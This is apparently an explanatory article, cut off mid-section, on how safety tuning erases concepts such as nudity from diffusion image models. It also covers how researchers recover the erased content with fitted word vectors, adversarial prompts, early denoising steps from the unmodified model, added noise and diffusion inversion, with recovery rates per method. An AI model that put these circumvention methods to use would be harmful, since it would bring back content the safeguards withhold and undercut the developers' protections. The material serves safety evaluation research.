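# Recovering suppressed content from safety-tuned text-to-image models, and the quality of the recovered images

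## How text-to-image models generate images, and where safety measures act

A text-to-image model is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most research on the safety of such models concerns diffusion models, which learn from captioned images to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that many of these studies use, learned from more than 2.32 billion images with English captions, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022). The images came from the web and included pornography and violence. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* warns that the training data contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without further safety mechanisms.

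One such mechanism is safety tuning, in which developers change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that it stops generating chosen content. Researchers have shown that altered prompts can often bring the content back. These attempts can be judged by whether the content returns at all, and by how good the image is compared with what the model would have generated before tuning.

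### From a prompt to a picture

Calvin University's course notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* generates an image from the harmless prompt "A watercolor painting of an otter", using a size of 512 by 512 pixels, 30 denoising steps, a guidance scale of 7.5 and a seed of 32. Each of these settings matters later for comparing the output of two models.

First, a network called the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. According to the CompVis card, the rest of the model receives the full sequence of vectors, not a single summary of the sentence. It doesn't receive the words themselves, so differently worded prompts with similar vectors can produce similar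 pictures.

Denoising a full-size picture pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the denoising into a smaller space. They trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a smaller version, called the latent, and a decoder restores the picture from it. In Stable Diffusion, the latent is one-eighth as wide and one-eighth as tall as the picture and has four channels, so the 786,432 numbers of a 512-by-512 colour picture become 16,384, or 48 times fewer. When generating a new picture, the program has nothing to compress, so it starts by filling a latent of that size with random numbers.

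The seed determines which random numbers these are. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the program draws the same otter again, while changing the seed changes the otter. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to the widely used Diffusers software, notes that processors and graphics cards have different random number generators, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* does not guarantee identical results across different hardware. On one machine, though, a researcher can give two models the same starting noise and prompt, and any difference between the pictures then comes from the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) did this in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, using the same four seeds per prompt for every method when they asked people to judge whether a painter's style had gone from a model's output.

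The denoising network does the central work. In Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, a common design for networks that take in an image and return one of the same size. To train it, developers take a captioned picture, compress it to a latent $z$, pick a time step $t$ at random and mix in the matching amount of noise $\epsilon$, which gives a noisy latent $z_t$. The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and the caption's vectors $c$, and has to predict the noise. The loss, which training drives down, is the average squared error of that prediction:

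$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\theta$ its weights. The formula is the same for every captioned picture, so lowering this loss makes the network better at drawing whatever the collection contains, including churches and nudity.

To generate a picture, the network predicts the noise in the current latent and the program subtracts part of it. In the otter example, this happens 30 times. Small steps are necessary because removing all the noise in a single prediction is extremely hard, as Schramowski and colleagues explain. Black Forest Labs (2025), a developer of image models, makes the step count adjustable in its FLUX.2 [flex] model and demonstrates it at 6, 20 and 50 steps. More steps add detail to the image but make generation slower.

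The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Each location in the picture produces a query $Q$, and each token of the prompt produces a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer compares every query with every key and hands each location a mixture of the values, weighted by how well the keys match:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and $d$, the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. *A-STAR* (2023) plots these weights for individual words, and in its examples the map for "cat" lies over the cat and the map for "bird" lies over the bird.

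Parts of the network other than cross-attention also hold knowledge of a subject. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, generated from different prompts. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt included the word "car", but self-attention, in which locations in the picture exchange information, contributed to the car's features either way. Cutting the link between a word and a picture may therefore leave intact much of what the network needs to draw the subject.

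### The guidance scale

Developers strengthen the influence of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out some of the captions (10 per cent of them for Stable Diffusion v1-3), so that the same network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the network makes both predictions, and the program combines them:

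$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, and the guidance scale $s$ multiplies it. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$.) At $s = 0$, the program ignores the prompt. At $s = 1$, it uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and above 1 it overshoots that prediction. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At the scale of 7.5 used for the otter, the combined value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

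A higher guidance scale produces images that follow the prompt more closely but vary less, which Ho and Salimans describe as trading diversity for the quality of individual samples. Raising the scale eventually stops helping. Schramowski and colleagues say that it usually ranges up to 20, and they mention visible artifacts at high settings. An image from a safety-tuned model may therefore look odd because of the guidance scale, so a fair comparison with the unmodified model uses the same scale for both.

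After the last step, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. The autoencoder loses some information, according to the CompVis card. The card also lists weaknesses of the model as a whole, which cannot write legible text, may draw faces badly, and struggles with arrangements such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. All of these limitations predate any safety tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) includes a table of the model components that erasure methods change. The decoder is not in that table, so the decoder's losses should affect a model's pictures equally before and after tuning.

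Newer models keep most of this sequence but replace some of the parts. According to its model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* uses a 32-billion-parameter transformer instead of the U-Net, and the company trained the transformer with the effect of guidance built in. The card's sample code still sets a seed, a number of steps and a guidance scale.

### Four places to intervene

Developers can apply safety measures to the training data, the weights of the trained model, or the sampling process, or they can filter prompts and images outside the model. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) classifies the measures this way, and *AEGIS* (2026) uses nearly the same list.

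Developers can filter a model's training data so that it never sees the content they want to suppress, but this takes a lot of compute and does not fully prevent the model from generating such content. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on data from which they had removed explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours according to Gandikota and colleagues. Gandikota and colleagues ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts from a public benchmark of requests that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The two versions differ in more than their training data, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

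In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained one model design repeatedly on collections that differed in their share of unsafe images. They generated 10,000 pictures with each resulting model, nine-tenths of them from prompts written to elicit unsafe content. When 9.6 per cent of the training images were unsafe, a safety classifier flagged 26.4 per cent of the output as unsafe. With no unsafe images in training, it still flagged 16.6 per cent. Discarding every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged left the rate at 13.6 per cent. These are not rates of sexual content, because the unsafe categories include weapons and disasters as well as nudity. Switching to a text encoder with its own safety training brought the rate down to 9.6 per cent. The researchers attribute much of the remainder to the image network's ability to assemble an unsafe picture from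 parts that were harmless in the training images.

Some safety measures change the model's weights. The developer starts from a finished model and either trains it a little further or computes an edit to the weights directly. When the target is a single named concept, this is called concept erasure. In Kim and Qi's example, once Van Gogh's style has been erased, a request for a painting in that style should produce a painting without it. Erasure takes far less computation than retraining. Gandikota and colleagues needed 1,000 small updates to the weights and no new images.

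Safety measures in the sampling process change the denoising steps but not the model's weights. The method of Schramowski and colleagues extends the guidance formula with a third prediction, which the network makes at each step for a text describing unwanted content. The program steers the image away from this content where the prompt would lead toward it. The steering starts after an adjustable delay, which preserves the picture's overall composition.

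External filters check the prompt or the finished image without changing what the model itself can generate. One type of prompt filter compares the prompt's vector with those of a list of forbidden prompts and rejects the prompt if any is too close (*Disciplined Diffusion*, 2026). The image filter that came with Stable Diffusion compares the finished image's vector with those of 17 preset concepts (*A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, 2025). If any match, the user gets a black square (*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025).

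### Why researchers test tuned models

Some papers make strong claims for weight changes. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method removes a concept permanently, that a user with access to the weights cannot circumvent it, and that the tuned weights are therefore safe to distribute. *AEGIS*, published three years later, still says that fine-tuning can fundamentally remove undesirable concepts. These claims cover all prompts, but a developer who enters the erased concept's name and gets a harmless image has tested only one prompt.

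In an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, about 1 per cent of the images each model generated from safe prompts were unsafe, however much unsafe material the model had trained on. The models differed only on prompts written to elicit unsafe content. The experiment varied the training data and did not involve erasure, but it gives good reason to expect that a safety-tuned model can look safe in everyday use and still fail under deliberate testing.

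How much a failure matters depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts its own model can filter prompts and pictures, ban users and repair faults quickly. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and delete the few lines of code that apply the filters. This happened early with Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues found that a public website, lexica.art, generated pictures that the model's image filter would have withheld. Operators can also remove safety measures in the sampling process. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) adds that a developer who discovers a fault after release cannot withdraw all the copies. The company's licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires operators to use filters or manual review and lets the company check on them at random, but this legal duty does not technically prevent operators from running the model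 without either. If an operator ignores the licence, the only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the data and the weights.

Black Forest Labs tunes its open models in several rounds and hires an outside firm, Cinder, to attack them before release. The company reports that tuning removed between 77 and 98 per cent of the vulnerabilities found in earlier checkpoints. The evaluation did not cover further training to undo the tuning, which anyone with the weights can also try. That is a separate problem from recovery, which from here on means getting suppressed content back without changing the tuned weights the developer released.

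## How safety tuning suppresses a concept

To make a model stop drawing churches, a developer has to choose which weights to change and what the model should draw instead when a prompt asks for a church. Most of the methods described here date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers still compare newer methods against many of them.

### Training the denoiser away from the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the denoising network to steer away from a concept when the prompt names it. The goal is to make an image less probable the more clearly it shows the concept $c$:

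$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The weights of the unmodified model are $\theta^*$, and those of the tuned model are $\theta$. The term $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability, under the unmodified model, that image $x$ shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets how strongly this probability penalizes the image.

A diffusion model doesn't compute these probabilities. Its noise prediction does, however, indicate the direction in which a noisy latent becomes more probable, and Bayes' rule turns the formula into a combination of predictions with and without the prompt. This gives a training target for the tuned network:

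$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\right]$$

The bracket contains the same difference that classifier-free guidance uses, but with a minus sign in front. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the unmodified network predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "church", so the word contributes 0.3. With $\eta = 1$ the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and with $\eta = 3$ it is −0.7. Guidance then magnifies the reversal. If the tuned network predicts −0.1 with the prompt and still predicts 0.2 without it, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, whereas the unmodified model gives 2.45.

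Training uses two copies of the network, one of them frozen. The copy being trained partly denoises random noise, with the concept's name as its prompt. The frozen copy makes its two predictions for the resulting latent, the program combines them into the target, and a small update moves the trained copy's prediction towards that target. The developer supplies only the concept's name, such as "church", because the frozen copy already encodes what churches look like.

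Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the other layers. When they erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it from pictures whose prompts named him and barely affected other painters' styles, while ESD-u also removed traces of it from those styles. They therefore recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. At a strength of $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83 per cent of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7 per cent. At $\eta = 10$, it removed 92 per cent of nudity cases but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 34 per cent.

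Erasing objects gave mixed results. A standard image classifier recognised a French horn in 99.6 per cent of the unmodified model's pictures for that prompt and in 0.4 per cent after erasure. For churches, the rate fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent. In some of these pictures, the tuning had removed the crosses but left the buildings. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a much stronger effect for ESD on the same classes, with 98.6 per cent of the pictures for the church prompt no longer classified as churches. Both teams used the same type of classifier, so the gap probably comes from how each team configured ESD or generated the pictures.

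ESD specifies only what the model should avoid, while other fine-tuning methods also choose a replacement. In the general form given by Kim and Qi, the tuned network's prediction for the erased concept must match the unmodified network's prediction for a target concept. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Receler* that Ablating Concepts, a 2023 method, maps "grumpy cat" to "cat" in this way.

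### Calculating the new weights directly

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights through many small updates. For some layers, a developer can instead specify the desired output and solve for the weights directly, which is called a closed-form solution. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) did this in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, using a method known as UCE.

UCE edits only two matrices in each cross-attention layer, the ones that turn a token's vector into its key and its value. The developer draws up a list $E$ of concepts to edit and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve, and gives each concept $c_i$ in $E$ a destination $c_i^*$. For a painter's name the destination might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The new matrix $W$ should treat the erased concept as the old matrix treated its destination, and should treat preserved concepts as before:

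$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert_2^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a straight line to points, and it has an exact solution. Let $A$ be the sum of $c_i c_i^T$ over the concepts to edit, $B$ the same kind of sum over the concepts to preserve, and $D$ the sum of $c_i^* c_i^T$, which pairs each edited concept with its destination. Then:

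$$W = W^{\text{old}}\,(D + B)\,(A + B)^{-1}$$

The lists of concepts to erase and preserve can conflict, as an extreme case with single numbers shows. Suppose the old weight is 0.8, an erased concept and a preserved concept both have the vector 1, and the destination's output is 0.2. The new weight is (0.2 + 0.8) / (1 + 1) = 0.5, which moves both concepts' outputs halfway from 0.8 to 0.2, so the first is only partly erased and the second is damaged. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and concepts interfere much less when their vectors point in different directions.

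A UCE edit takes less than a minute. TIME, an earlier closed-form method, penalised all changes to the matrix equally, so an edit that made the model depict doctors as women could do the same to teachers. UCE's preserve list lets a developer name concepts to protect, such as teachers. UCE does not change the text encoder, the self-attention layers or the rest of the U-Net. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on UCE's objective, solving a version of it repeatedly to produce a sparse matrix, one in which many entries are zero.

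### Updating selected weights and adding modules

SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that most affect the concept. Fan and colleagues first calculate how strongly each weight affects the network's error on images of the concept. They then freeze the half with the smaller effect and train the rest on two goals. The first is to make the network's prediction for the concept match its prediction for a different concept, so that a request for a church might produce a golf ball. The second is to preserve the model's ability to generate everything else, using an ordinary training loss on other images.

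The choice of weights affected image quality. Fan and colleagues erased airplanes from a small model that generates tiny pictures, once by changing the weights they had selected and once by changing the same number of weights picked at random. After the random selection, the model sometimes produced noise when prompted for an airplane, and its pictures of other classes got worse.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, wanted to erase up to 100 concepts at once, and they started from a weakness in edits that change only the concept's own name. The text encoder blends each word with its context, so in "an airplane in the blue sky" the vectors for the other words carry traces of the airplane. In one of their tests on a model that had not been tuned, such traces alone were enough to draw a puppy. MACE deals with this in stages:

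1. A closed-form edit, similar to UCE's, changes the keys and values of the surrounding words to what they would have been if the prompt had said "sky" instead of "airplane". The airplane's own keys and values stay the same at this point.
2. The unmodified model draws eight pictures of each concept, and a segmentation tool outlines the concept in them. Training then reduces the attention that the outlined area pays to the concept's name. The trained part is a LoRA, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix.
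3. A second closed-form calculation merges the LoRAs for all the concepts into one set of key and value matrices.

The second stage concentrates on the later, less noisy denoising steps because the early steps settle only the general layout, such as a face. Lu and colleagues chose this focus so they could erase one person called Paul without affecting other people with that name.

MACE merges its added parts into the original matrices, while other methods keep them separate. SPM, the method in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, adds very small adapters that reduce a layer's input to a single number and use it to scale a correction. A developer can train the adapters on one diffusion model and move them to another without further training. The drawback may be weak suppression. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned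 Diffusion Models*, ran a nudity detector on images generated from I2P, the benchmark behind the earlier nudity counts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. The detector found 851 exposed body parts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 704 with SPM. Ahn and Jung suspect that nudity survives because SPM keeps the original parameters.

Receler also keeps the original weights, but it adds a small network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The erasers have 0.37 per cent as many parameters as the U-Net. Huang and colleagues train them on the same target as ESD, with an extra term that penalises any eraser output outside the area where attention maps locate the concept. If the concept is a church, for example, a picture of a church on a hill should keep the same hill. They also train the erasers against adversarial prompts.

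All of these methods originally targeted U-Nets, but newer image models use transformers. *Mosaic* (2026) adapted MACE's merging step to a transformer's weights so that it could include MACE in its comparisons. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning models this large takes too much compute, and that closed-form edits degrade the images as more concepts are removed. Their method, BLOCK, replaces only the narrow layer that carries information from the text encoder into the image network.

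The replacement, a transcoder, learns to imitate the original layer while splitting its work into many features, only a few of which are active for any one word. The developer then finds the features that respond to the concept's name and redirects them. Training needs only prompts and the original layer's outputs, so the large image network never has to run. On FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, Kumar and colleagues report removing painting styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the best competing method. They call the change persistent even against someone who has the weights, because the original layer is gone, but BLOCK leaves the rest of the image network unchanged.

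### Changing the text encoder

A developer can also tune the text encoder and leave the denoising network unchanged. The tuned encoder turns an unsafe prompt into roughly the vectors that a safe prompt would have produced, so the network that receives them generates a safe image.

Safe-CLIP, from 2023, fine-tunes CLIP on sets containing a safe caption, an unsafe caption and a matching picture for each. Kim and Qi point out that the tuned encoder can be used in any image model with the same CLIP encoder, whereas developers who edit the denoising network have to repeat the work for each design. However, tuning the encoder requires a large, carefully assembled dataset.

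DES, the 2025 method of Ahn and Jung, needs only text, and takes 90 seconds to train. They start with 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each unsafe prompt they find the safe prompt whose vector $s^*$ is least similar to it, and they subtract some of the direction $n$ that the encoder assigns to the word "nudity":

$$t = s^* - \lambda \frac{n}{\lVert n \rVert}$$

The subtraction is necessary because even harmless prompts have vectors that lean slightly towards $n$. One loss term pulls the unsafe prompt's vector towards $t$. Another keeps safe prompts close to their original vectors, but allows more change in those that already resemble $n$. A third moves the vector for "nudity" to that of an empty prompt, so the word loses its meaning. In the I2P test described above, the detector's count fell from 851 to 16 with DES and to 404 with Safe-CLIP.

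These numbers are for a tuned encoder attached to an unchanged image network. In their paper on BLOCK, Kumar and colleagues note that replacing the text encoder undoes this kind of removal. FLUX.1 has more than one text encoder, and Ahn and Jung had to train each separately.

### Training on preferences and rewards

Other developers borrow direct preference optimisation from language models, where it trains a model to favour the answers that people prefer. For image models, each training example consists of a prompt with a preferred image and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred image more likely relative to the rejected one. AlignGuard (earlier called SafetyDPO) and Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) use a safe image as the preferred one and an unsafe image as the rejected one. The objective depends only on this comparison, so it doesn't need a fixed noise target like ESD's.

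Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, object that such pairs are fixed in advance, while the model's behaviour changes as training goes on. Their own method scores pictures that the model generates during training. The score comes from a network that, like CLIP, gives pictures and texts comparable vectors. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the program averages the vectors of some safe descriptions, subtracts the average for unsafe ones, and scales the result to length one. This gives a safety direction $v$.
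2. The model draws several pictures for a prompt with text vector $z_T$. If $z_T$ points against the safety direction, the program replaces it with $z_T + \alpha v$, rescaled to length one. Otherwise it keeps $z_T$.
3. Each picture's reward $r$ is the similarity between its vector and the text vector from the previous step.
4. The program subtracts the average reward for the group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For two pictures with rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, the results are −1 and +1.
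5. An update to the U-Net makes the denoising steps behind the better pictures more likely and the others less likely. Limits on each update keep the model from drifting too far.

The shift in the second step matters because an ordinary reward for following the prompt would teach the model to draw unsafe pictures well. Comparing pictures only within a group keeps prompts with unusually large rewards from dominating the training.

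The headline results of *SafeDiffusion-R1* come from two versions of the method, and no single model achieved both. One version reduced the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P from 646 to 15, but a broader classifier still classed 33.4 per cent of its pictures as inappropriate, compared with 48.9 per cent for the unmodified model. The other version reduced that share to 18.1 per cent, with 31 body parts detected. Older methods have also stayed in use for comparison. Kumar and colleagues compared their method with ESD, UCE, SalUn, MACE, SPM and Receler, and Ahn and Jung had included Safe-CLIP a year earlier.

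### Filtering the training data instead

All of these methods start from a model that has already learned the concept. Fan and colleagues treat retraining from scratch, without the unwanted images, as the gold standard for tuning to approximate. They could do this only for their small model. After retraining without airplanes, the model generated unrelated images when prompted for an airplane, and its images of the other classes were as good as before.

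Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the large-scale example of filtering training data. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues cite user reports that removing explicit images and other subjects from the training data may have hurt output quality. Lu and colleagues state more firmly that version 2.0 draws ordinary content less well than earlier versions. Both groups repeat this judgement from other sources and did not measure it. Few people can afford to repeat the training with only the filter changed, so the link between filtering and output quality remains plausible but unproven. The training data for the next release, 2.1, was filtered less aggressively.

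Filtering can have other side effects. The UCE paper by Gandikota and colleagues cites earlier findings that removing some unwanted content can expose other unwanted content, and that removing toxic material can introduce new biases. A developer who discovers such a problem after training has to pay to retrain the model. Tuning a model also suppressed more nudity than filtering its data in at least one test. The ESD paper reports that, on I2P, version 1.4 tuned with ESD produced 134 images with exposed body parts, about a third as many as version 2.0.

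However, that comparison covers one set of prompts, and the counts don't capture a difference between filtering and tuning. A filter removes pictures regardless of their captions, so to the extent that it works, the network has no examples of the concept to learn from. Tuning has to counteract a concept the network has already learned, and most methods do so through particular words.

### Objectives defined on a limited set of prompts

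The choice of words is part of each method. ESD's loss uses the name of the concept as its only prompt. UCE guarantees a compromise only for the entries on its two lists and has no term for anything else. DES trains on 6,911 pairs, and SafeDiffusion-R1 on about 1,900 unsafe prompts and more than 7,100 ordinary ones. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) tested MACE on explicit content with two word lists, training it once with the original list and once with a list from another method.

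Suppression usually extends somewhat beyond the list, because similar prompts have similar vectors. The loss doesn't determine how far it extends, so this has to be tested. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer draws cars on request but may still draw jeeps, because the edit cut the link from the word "car" but not the one from "jeep". *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* makes the same criticism of closed-form methods in general, saying that they represent a concept by a few short prompts that name it, and that paraphrases without the name consistently get past the edit.

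A few methods avoid this dependence on words. Ahn and Jung describe SafeGen, which trains the self-attention layers on images alone, so that sexual content comes out as a blurred mosaic whatever the prompt. They say it also censors harmless images and leaves visible artifacts.

For most of the other methods, the loss reaches its minimum once the listed prompts no longer produce the concept. A network can reach this same minimum either by losing the ability to draw the concept, such as a church, or by keeping that ability but no longer connecting it to those prompts.

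## Suppressed or removed: what the model still contains

From here on, a concept counts as suppressed if the usual prompts no longer produce it. It counts as removed only if no combination of prompt and random starting noise can produce it through ordinary generation with the released weights unchanged.

Removal is much harder to prove, because there are always untried prompts and seeds, and a single clear picture of a church from any of them would disprove it. There must also be a limit on what noise counts as "ordinary", since a model might produce almost anything from sufficiently strange noise. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) therefore says that a model has forgotten a concept when it can no longer generate it "with a reasonable likelihood".

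When a safety-tuned model responds to a prompt for an unsafe concept with a harmless picture, the concept may have been either suppressed or removed. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) points out that a diffusion model draws something coherent even when the prompt is a random string of letters. Researchers therefore use probes, which are tests that give the model another route to the concept. A probe may itself supply part of the concept, and the more it supplies, the weaker the evidence that the concept is still in the weights.

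### Concept inversion

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They assumed access to the tuned weights and a few example pictures of the erased concept, but did not change the weights. Instead of the concept's name, they gave the model a new word vector fitted to the example pictures. This technique, textual inversion, was already used to add a subject of the user's choice to a model's vocabulary.

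The study tested seven erasure methods. Five change the model's weights and two act during sampling. Across ten everyday objects, a classifier recognised the object in 77.9 per cent of the unmodified model's pictures. After erasure with ESD, the rate was 0.2 per cent when the prompt used the object's name and 60.1 per cent when it used the fitted vector. For UCE, the two rates were 2.9 and 59.4 per cent. With ESD and the fitted vector, the classifier recognised churches in 87.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 79.6 per cent for the unmodified model.

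Not every object was recovered. With Forget-Me-Not, which trains the model to pay less attention to the concept's name, churches stayed at zero with either input, while parachutes rose from 2.0 to 93.4 per cent. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods were probably filtering inputs, and that the concepts could still be reached through new vectors.

A vector fitted to pictures of churches might supply the concept of a church itself instead of recovering it from the model. Pham and colleagues tested this in two ways. They compared concepts that are common in Stable Diffusion's training data with others that are probably absent from it, and they trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's data. In both experiments, textual inversion worked significantly worse for the missing concept. A model trained without the concept is the right comparison,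 but handwritten digits are very different from photographs of churches, and worse results don't rule out some success without any prior knowledge of the concept.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two ways tuning might work. In guidance-based avoidance, tuning changes how the prompt steers the denoising. The word "church" steers the latent away from churches, but the network can still readily produce pictures of them. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers towards churches, but tuning has made such pictures improbable, so the model draws something similar instead.

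To see which description fits which method, they erased ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides UCE and both versions of ESD, they tested four other methods:

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the network gets worse at pictures of the concept.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
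- RECE repeats a closed-form edit, each time targeting vectors that still regenerate the concept.
- STEREO looks for adversarial prompts and then trains the model against them.

Some of the probes search for an input that restores the concept, either a fitted word vector or an adversarial prompt. Others provide visual context, for instance by using the unmodified model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the tuned model for the rest. Another adds extra noise throughout generation, so that the latent can depart from the trajectory set by tuning. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object, with unrelated concepts in the last column for comparison.

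| Method | Concept's name | Fitted vector | Adversarial prompt | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
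| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u look like avoidance under every probe in the table, and gradient ascent looks most like destruction. RECE is harder to classify because it held up well against adversarial prompts, but a fitted vector restored the object in more than half of the pictures. STEREO resisted most probes, but its recovery rate rose from 3.2 to 21.2 per cent when the unmodified model had completed ten steps instead of five. The task vector method resisted fitted vectors, but the tuned model recognisably filled in a hole that Lu and colleagues cut in Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues accept that the division between avoidance and destruction is not absolute.

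The hole-filling scores are less informative than this example. The classifier took the whole picture as input, most of which lay outside the hole, so it recognised the object in at least 61.7 per cent of cases for every method. A second score measured how similar the filled area alone was to the concept's name. ESD-u scored slightly lower than gradient ascent on this measure, the opposite of what one would expect from their mechanisms.

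The added-noise probe is more relevant to the definition of removal because it supplies no picture or special vector. Its rates are overstated, since Lu and colleagues kept the best match from several attempts. But they also ran a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of fresh noise at each step. With it, the classifier recognised the concept in 13.0 per cent of pictures for ESD-u, 16.9 for UCE and 20.4 for ESD-x, compared with almost none under the usual deterministic sampler. It's hard to call a concept removed when it reappears this often under a commonly used sampler.

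Lu and colleagues also tracked the images each model generated as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and the task vector method, the images moved steadily towards one substitute. With ESD, they became varied and came to resemble the model's unprompted images. This fits the proposed mechanisms, but the researchers acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, so the pattern alone can't identify a method.

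As the last column of the table shows, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only about 52 per cent of pictures after gradient ascent or STEREO, compared with 75 per cent after UCE. Part of the two methods' resistance may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than destruction of the erased concept. General damage can't be the whole explanation, because the models still draw other objects recognisably about half the time but almost never draw the erased one, so they have lost something specific to it.

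### Looking for the concept in the starting noise

A researcher can also test whether some starting noise makes a tuned model generate an erased concept, such as a church. Rusanovsky and colleagues used diffusion inversion, which works backwards from a finished picture to a starting noise that should reproduce it. They needed the tuned weights and a captioned picture of the erased concept. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, but not every combination.

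A successful reconstruction had to be close to the original picture and start from the kind of noise the model might plausibly receive in normal use.

The researchers measured closeness with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two pictures pixel by pixel and rises as they become more alike. Church pictures scored between 28.71 and 28.76 decibels on seven tuned models, which corresponds to a typical error of about 9 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Van Gogh pictures scored slightly lower, between 27.27 and 27.61, and parachutes scored higher, between 32.33 and 32.50. The researchers attributed these differences to texture, because brushstrokes and brickwork are harder to reproduce than open sky.

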